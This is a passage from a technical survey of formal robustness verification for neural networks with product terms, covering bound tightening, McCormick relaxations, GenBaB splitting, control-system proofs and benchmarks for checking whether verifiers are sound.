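| 5 | 30 | 24.7% | 81.1% |
| 5 | 81 | 88.0% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 24 | 0.0% | 80.2% |
| 8 | 70 | 0.6% | 91.6% |

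At degree 8, VPN proved almost none of the images robust, although the attack failed on most of them. The verifier β-CROWN proved 62.0% and 73.5% of images robust on the ReLU networks of matching size, but those networks compute different functions, so these figures are not a direct comparison of the two methods.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute the failure to interval errors that build up at each step. VPN avoids intervals for the margin but still needs them for the Hessian. Each step of the Hessian calculation multiplies the existing ranges by the range of 1 + aₙ and adds new terms. Overestimating the Hessian makes α too large, and the added quadratic then puts the bound far below the margin. They acknowledge that VPN is still far from being able to verify the best-performing deep polynomial networks, but cite evidence that networks of lower degree can be accurate enough.

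### Later work and the missing test

These experiments did not include tuned McCormick planes. The weak results of DeepT-Fast suggest that a fixed blend is not enough, but they do not show how much tuning would help. The calculation for 16 hidden units gives a reason to expect the added quadratic to outperform tuned planes at degree 2. The result is harder to predict at degree 8, where VPN fails, because a backward pass could give the planes tighter ranges than intervals do.

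A search for later papers found no such test on a polynomial classifier. *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), a survey of networks that multiply signals elementwise, describes only one verification method for them. The closest test of tuned planes is in the GenBaB paper by Shi and colleagues, where the networks are used to plan the output of power plants. The networks are ordinary, but the physical constraints attached to them contain products and squares. Without splitting, the verifier proved 16 of the 22 cases for which an attack found no counterexample.

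*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) uses exact algebra instead of bounds. The boundary between two classes of a polynomial network is the set of solutions to a polynomial equation. The method finds every point on this boundary where the distance to the input could be smallest, including complex solutions, and keeps the nearest real one. This gives the exact Euclidean robustness radius whenever the algebraic problem can be solved, but the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables. The theory also covers a different kind of network, in which each neuron raises one weighted sum to a fixed power.

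Such a power depends on one variable, so a verifier can bound it directly instead of as a chain of products. *BernBRS* (2026) does this for neurons that apply a polynomial to one weighted sum z. It picks a slope s, subtracts the line sz from the polynomial, and writes the remainder in a form whose smallest and largest coefficients bound its values. Adding sz back to each of these coefficients gives two parallel lines that bound the polynomial. These bounds can be loose. For z² on [−1, 1] with slope 0, the coefficients are 1, −1 and 1, so the lower line is −1, although z² is never below 0.

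## What to do when the bound proves nothing

When the lower bound is zero or less, either the property is false or the relaxation is too loose. It makes sense to try the cheapest remedies first and leave splitting until last, because every split adds another problem to solve:

1. Search for a counterexample.
2. Find which relaxation loses the most.
3. Tighten the ranges that this relaxation uses.
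4. Tune the planes.
5. Split a range in two and treat each part as a new problem.

To search for a counterexample, α,β-CROWN moves each input in a large batch in the direction that lowers F, the function that has to stay positive. Li and colleagues explain that after each step it moves any input that has left the box back inside, and that after a split it searches again in every part, since counterexamples may be easier to find in a smaller region. A failed search is still useful because no sound lower bound can exceed the lowest value of F that it found. If that value is 0.02 and the verifier's bound is −3, a proof has to close more than 99% of the gap between them.

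### Finding the relaxation that loses most

We can divide the looseness of a lower bound exactly among the relaxations that cause it. We run the network on the input at which the linear lower bound is lowest and record the value of every operation. For each relaxed operation, we multiply the gap between its value and that of the linear function that replaced it by the absolute value of the operation's coefficient in the backward pass. The results add up to the difference between the network's output and the bound at that input, because the backward pass replaces one operation at a time. For an upper bound, we use the input at which the bound is highest.

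In the attention example, the score q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ had an upper bound of 3z₁ + z₂ + 4. This bound reaches its maximum of 8 at z₁ = z₂ = 1, where the true score is 5. Both product planes are exact at this input. The whole loss of 3 comes from k₂ = max(0, z₂), which has a coefficient of −3 and equals 1 here, but which the verifier replaced with 0. Replacing k₂ with the line z₂/3 instead lowers the maximum from 8 to 7, while the line z₂ raises it from 8 to 9, because the worst input moves to z₂ = −1. Since the worst input can move, the losses need recalculating after every change.

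*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) proposes five measurements that give a rougher diagnosis of a whole network and do not depend on a particular verifier. One compares the lowest margin found by sampling with the interval bound. For the last 16 cases of a benchmark of MNIST networks, the difference between the two was at least 200,000 times the sampled margin, which suggests that the ranges are very loose. Another measurement estimates how many inputs the margin effectively depends on. This estimate exceeded 1,000 for seven cases of an image benchmark, and at most two of five verifiers could prove each of these. Splitting one input at a time is unlikely to help much in such cases.

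### Tightening the ranges

If one product loosens the bound more than the others, the natural next step is to narrow the ranges of its two factors. Cutting both widths by 10% reduces the product's worst error by 19%. If the ranges came from interval arithmetic, the verifier can try to tighten them by running backward passes for these two factors alone.

Planes that fail to prove the property everywhere may still prove it on part of the box, and the verifier can then discard that part. Take the earlier example with x = 2t + 1, y = 1 + t and t in [−1, 1], and suppose we must prove xy > −0.3. The lower planes are −t − 1 and 7t − 1, and the best lower bound from blending them is −1. But −t − 1 is above −0.3 whenever t < −0.7, and 7t − 1 is above −0.3 whenever t > 0.1, so only t in [−0.7, 0.1] is left to check. On this range, x lies in [−0.4, 1.2] and y in [0.3, 1.1], so the low-corner plane becomes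 0.2t + 0.02, which never falls below −0.12. This proves the property without splitting.

*Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a method included in α,β-CROWN, applies this idea to whole networks. It uses linear constraints, many of which bound propagation already produces, to shrink the input box and tighten the ranges inside the network. It runs on a GPU without an external solver. It tightened bounds on several benchmarks and often reduced the number of subproblems. The gain can be small when there are many inputs, because a linear constraint cuts off a slanted corner of the box, and the smallest box around the remainder may be almost as large as the original.

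### Splitting one product, and many

If the verifier cannot tighten the ranges any further and tuning has failed, the remaining option is to split. On the example box, with x in [−1, 3] and y in [0, 2], the product of the widths is 8.

| Split | Subproblems | Product of widths in each | Worst error, both planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| x in halves | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| x and y in halves | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
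| x in quarters | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

Splitting one factor's range in half halves the worst error and creates two subproblems. Splitting both ranges in half creates four subproblems and quarters the error, as does splitting one range into four equal parts. For a single product, the worst error in each subproblem therefore depends only on the number of equal parts, not on which range is split.

The choice of which factor's range to halve matters when one factor appears in several products. In an attention layer, each key coordinate is multiplied by the matching query coordinate of every word, so in a 32-word sentence, halving the range of one key coordinate halves the error of 32 products.

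Splitting an input can narrow both factors at once. In the example with x = 2t + 1 and y = 1 + t, halving the range of t halves both widths, so two subproblems are enough to quarter the error. The table shows the results of repeatedly splitting the part with the lowest bound, using the best blend in each part.

| Parts of the range of t | Lower bound on xy |
|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | −1 |
| [−1, 0], [0, 1] | −0.5 |
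| [−1, −0.5], [−0.5, 0], [0, 1] | −0.25 |
| [−1, −0.75], [−0.75, −0.5], [−0.5, 0], [0, 1] | −0.125 |

The last bound is the true minimum.

If n products share no factors, halving all their errors takes 2^n subproblems and quartering them takes 4^n. For ten products, that is 1,024 and about a million subproblems. Halving every input range instead takes 2^d subproblems for d inputs, however many products there are, and quarters the error of every product whose factors are linear in the inputs. This is practical for a controller with four inputs, which needs 16 subproblems, but not for an image with 784 pixels.

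These counts are worst cases, because a verifier stops splitting a part once it has proved the property there. Suppose the bound is −2 and each split raises it by 0.5 in both parts. Five levels of splitting raise the bound to 0.5 in every part, so the proof takes 32 subproblems even if the network has many more than five products.

### How GenBaB chooses a split

GenBaB, a method by Shi and colleagues, splits the ranges of quantities inside the network. Any quantity that feeds a nonlinear operation can be split, so the method must select both the quantity and the split point.

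The method splits a range at the point that minimises the total volume between the upper and lower bounds across the two parts. To save time, it calculates these points in advance for a grid of possible ranges between −5 and 5 and stores them in a table. During verification it looks up the nearest entry, and splits in the middle if the table has no valid one. Preparing the table took about 13 minutes for an LSTM and 12 for a vision transformer, and a table for multiplication takes up 800 MB.

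For a product on its own, the best place to split x is always the middle of its range. If we split at a fraction s of the range, the total volume is proportional to s² + (1 − s)², which is smallest at s = ½. The table can improve on this only when x is also an input to another function. In an LSTM, for example, the cell state is an input to both a multiplication and a tanh, and GenBaB adds the volumes for the two.

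To choose which quantity to split, GenBaB estimates the new bound for each candidate without a full backward pass:

1. Recompute the relaxations of the operations that use the candidate directly.
2. Propagate the bound back through these operations, reusing the stored results for the rest of the network.
3. Replace the candidate with its own linear bounds in terms of the network's input, saved from the first verification attempt.
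4. Minimise the result over the input box.

An older rule for ReLU networks stops before the third step and ignores the linear terms. Shi and colleagues compared the two rules on a CIFAR-10 network with four layers of 100 neurons and sine activations. With splits in the middle, the older rule verified 9 of 100 images and the new one verified 56. Optimising the split points raised the new rule's count to 60. On a GELU network with layers of 500 neurons, the older rule with middle splits and the full method each verified 39 images. The paper has no such comparison for networks with product terms.

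After a split, GenBaB updates only the range it has split and keeps all other intermediate ranges. It adds the split to the bound as a constraint with a nonnegative multiplier β. In the example with x = 2t + 1 and y = 1 + t, if we split x at 1 and leave the range of y at [0, 2], the low-corner plane in the part with x ≥ 1 is y, or 1 + t. Its minimum is 0, at t = −1, but x is −1 there, which is outside this part. Since 1 − x is never positive when x ≥ 1, y + β(1 − x) is also a valid lower bound. With β = ½, it equals 1 for every t, which is the true minimum in this part.

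In the part with x ≤ 1, keeping the old range of y makes the bound somewhat looser. The best bound is −0.67, compared with −0.5 if the verifier also updates the range of y to [0, 1].

### What splitting added in practice

Shi and colleagues compared tuned bounds with GenBaB on networks that contain product terms. The table shows how many instances each verified. The CIFAR-10 instances are those that untuned bounds could not verify.

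| Network | No splitting | Splitting only ReLUs | GenBaB | Most that could be proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, MNIST | 82 | – | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 32 units | 16 | – | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM, CIFAR-10, 64 units | 9 | – | 14 | 100 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
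| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |
| Power flow | 16 | 21 | 22 | 22 |

An attack found a counterexample to one of the 23 instances in the power-flow benchmark, and GenBaB settled the other 22. PROVER verified 63, 8 and 3 instances on the three LSTMs. DeepT verified at most one instance on each transformer.

The transformers gained the most, but almost all of that gain came from splitting ReLUs. Also splitting the other operations, including the products, verified only one or two more instances per network. One reason may be that splitting a ReLU at 0 makes it exactly linear in both parts, which removes its error, whereas halving a factor's range only halves a product's error. Even in the power-flow benchmark, splitting only ReLUs verified 21 instances with GenBaB's selection rule and 18 with an older rule.

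The LSTMs contain no ReLUs, so their smaller gains must come from splitting the inputs to products, sigmoids and tanh functions. None of the experiments isolates the effect of splitting products.

GenBaB's splitting also verified more images on Wei and colleagues' three small attention networks. The count rose from 444 to 450 on the smallest network, from 388 to 455 on the medium one and from 176 to 232 on the largest.

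### Pieces and integer variables

Piecewise McCormick relaxation, a technique from global optimisation, is another way to organise the splits. It divides one factor's range into pieces, gives each piece its own four planes, and uses binary variables to let a solver choose the piece.

On the example box, divide x into [−1, 1] and [1, 3]. The variables b₁ and b₂ show which piece is active, and each piece has its own copies of x and y:

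- x = x₁ + x₂, y = y₁ + y₂ and b₁ + b₂ = 1
- −b₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ b₁ and b₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ 3b₂
- 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 2b₁ and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 2b₂

The low-corner planes of the two pieces combine into z ≥ −y₁ + y₂, where z is the product. If b₁ = 1, then x₂ and y₂ must be 0, which leaves z ≥ −y₁, the plane for the left piece. The other planes combine in the same way. With K equal pieces, the worst error falls to W/(4K).

A solver usually begins by letting b₁ and b₂ take fractional values. At that stage the bound is no better than with the original four planes, and it improves only as the solver fixes these variables at 0 or 1, which amounts to splitting. The advantage is that a mature solver decides which products to split and in what order. However, 64 products with four pieces each need 256 such variables, in addition to those for the rest of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP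 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN uses integer variables only for smaller networks.

### Cutting the box with extra constraints

If an extra linear constraint rules out part of the box, there are planes that bound the product more tightly than the usual four. SCIP, an academic solver for global optimisation, can find such constraints by solving linear programs over the rest of the problem. It then uses them to tighten the relaxation of the product.

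A network verifier can get a constraint of this kind by bounding x − y as an extra node. With x = 2t + 1 and y = 1 + t, the difference x − y equals t, so it is at least −1. The constraint x ≥ y − 1 cuts off the corner (−1, 2) of the example box. On the region that remains,

xy ≥ (4x + 11y − 12)/9.

At the centre of the box, where the product is 1, this plane has height 1/3 and both original lower planes have height −1. Using it with the low-corner plane, −y, raises the lower bound on xy from −1 to −0.57 without splitting.

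The new plane is sound only where the constraint holds. At the excluded corner (−1, 2), it equals 2/3, while the product is −2. For regions like this one, the verifier must check the slanted edge x = y − 1 as well as the corners. The product along that edge is y² − y, which curves upwards, so a lower plane can cross it between two corners. The verifier therefore checks the point on the edge where the product minus the plane is smallest. Here the plane touches the product at (1/3, 4/3) without crossing it.

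### Control problems

Splitting the input works well for many control problems because the input is the state of a physical system, which may have only a few variables. With two state variables, halving both ranges creates four subproblems. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU.

Product terms are common in these problems. In a stability proof for a continuous-time system, for example, the energy-like function V changes at a rate equal to the dot product of its gradient and the system's velocity, both of which depend on the state. α,β-CROWN handles the gradient by adding nodes for the derivatives to the computation graph, then bounding the enlarged graph as usual.

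The property also has to take a form that the verifier can check on a box. V usually has to fall only in a region where it is below some level ρ, and this region is rarely a box. For a system that moves in discrete steps, Li and colleagues therefore ask the verifier to prove that every state in a surrounding box meets at least one of two conditions:

- V is at least ρ.
- V falls by a required fraction in the next step, and the next state is still in the box.

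If this holds, every state in the box with V below ρ leads to the rest point.

Close to the rest point, V and its rate of change both approach zero, so even a small relaxation error can make the proof fail. For continuous-time systems, Li and colleagues exclude a small region around the rest point from the proof. The proof then shows that the system enters this region and stays there, which is slightly weaker than showing that it reaches the rest point.

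α,β-CROWN has two main rules for choosing which state variable to split. One picks the widest range. The other multiplies each width by the size of that variable's coefficient in the linear lower bound and picks the largest result. Li and colleagues often prefer the second rule, but note that it isn't always better.

If splitting still takes too long and retraining is possible, the verifier's bounds can be added to the training objective. For a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained only on counterexamples.

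The same tutorial uses α,β-CROWN for other control tasks, such as bounding the states a system can reach, proving that it stays in a safe region, and planning actions.

### Is the verifier loose or wrong?

A loose verifier reports a lower bound below the true minimum. If it reports one above the true minimum, it is wrong. A single input whose output is below the reported bound is enough to reveal the error, apart from rounding. Several cheap checks can find such errors:

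- **Corner test.** Apply it to the coefficients that the program actually uses for each product. This catches swapped range ends and sign errors.
- **Sampling.** Run the network on random inputs and compare every intermediate value with its range and linear bounds. The first node that fails shows where to look.
- **Zero radius.** Shrink the box to a single point. Both bounds should then equal the network's output.
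- **Comparison with an attack.** Count the instances for which an attack finds no counterexample. No sound verifier can prove more than that.

ACT, a verifier in the 2026 competition, includes a sampling check. But sampling can easily miss an error near a corner, which the corner test finds immediately. If a plane is wrong only in the last 1% of each factor's range and the factors vary independently and uniformly, about one sample in 10,000 will find the error.

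Shi and colleagues noticed a probable error in an earlier paper by comparing its results with those of an attack. The paper had reported verifying 96 of 100 images for a sigmoid network, but the attack found counterexamples for eight of them, so at most 92 could be verified correctly.

In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, according to Ladner and colleagues. The organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier competitions accepted inputs slightly outside the stated limits, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. Now the input has to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output meets the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the answer still earns points but doesn't count as evidence against a verifier that proved the property.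 α,β-CROWN came first among the 13 tools listed.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Comparing verifiers does not help when only one of them reports a proof and nobody can find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case from the 2023 competition. The verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no other participant could show otherwise. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

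Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark with planted counterexamples. For each one, they chose a random input near an original example and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. At the same time, they trained the network to resist attacks everywhere else, so that a verifier's initial search would be unlikely to find the planted input. They then ran a stronger attack and removed every instance whose counterexample it found. They also added ordinary instances, so that developers could not assume every property was false.

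The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. It revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The networks include vision transformers, which contain product terms, and simpler networks without them.

The 2025 competition used a version of this benchmark in which every instance has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug. But *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists only linear layers, convolutions and ReLUs in that version's networks, so a verifier could pass this test even if its rule for products were wrong.

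Troxell and colleagues took the opposite approach and built 225 instances designed to be robust. A verifier that reports a counterexample to a robust instance is wrong, and one that gives no answer is too loose, too slow or unable to process the network. They tested five verifiers with a limit of ten minutes per instance. Three wrongly reported counterexamples: Marabou for five instances, NeuralSAT for two and nnenum for one. Many of these errors came from numerical tolerances, for example when the perturbation radius was 99.9% of the largest safe radius.

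A separate test with instances that were not robust revealed a more serious bug in an unnamed verifier. The property listed several alternative ways to produce a counterexample, and the verifier should have reported a proof only after ruling out all of them. Instead, it returned the result for the last alternative it checked, so it could report a proof even when an earlier alternative had produced a counterexample. The developers have since fixed the bug. A loop over the parts of a split box needs the same care, because the verifier must prove the property on every part.

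Three groups of instances test attention and polynomial networks. The table shows how many each verifier proved.

| Instances | Total | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou, nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Linear attention | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Marabou and nnenum could not process any of these networks, and PyRAT could not process linear attention, which replaces softmax with a simpler formula. None of the wrong answers was on an attention network.

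The attention instances are a weak test of how tight a bound is. To guarantee robustness, Troxell and colleagues gave each network a margin larger than a crude limit on how far its output could move. The true minimum is therefore probably well above zero, and even fairly loose bounds may be enough to prove that it is positive.

The polynomial instances are harder, but their labels are less certain. Each network raises weighted sums of the inputs to a fixed power. The authors placed each input close to a known point on the boundary between the classes, then ran 50 numerical searches for any other part of the boundary inside the box. Finding none is strong evidence, but not proof, that an instance is robust.

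Troxell and colleagues also varied the degree and the distance from the box to the known boundary point. They ran α,β-CROWN on five instances per setting with a five-minute limit. The verifier proved all five at every degree they tested up to 16, but only two at degree 22. At degree 10, it proved all five when the distance was 0.005, four at 0.001 and one at 0.0001.
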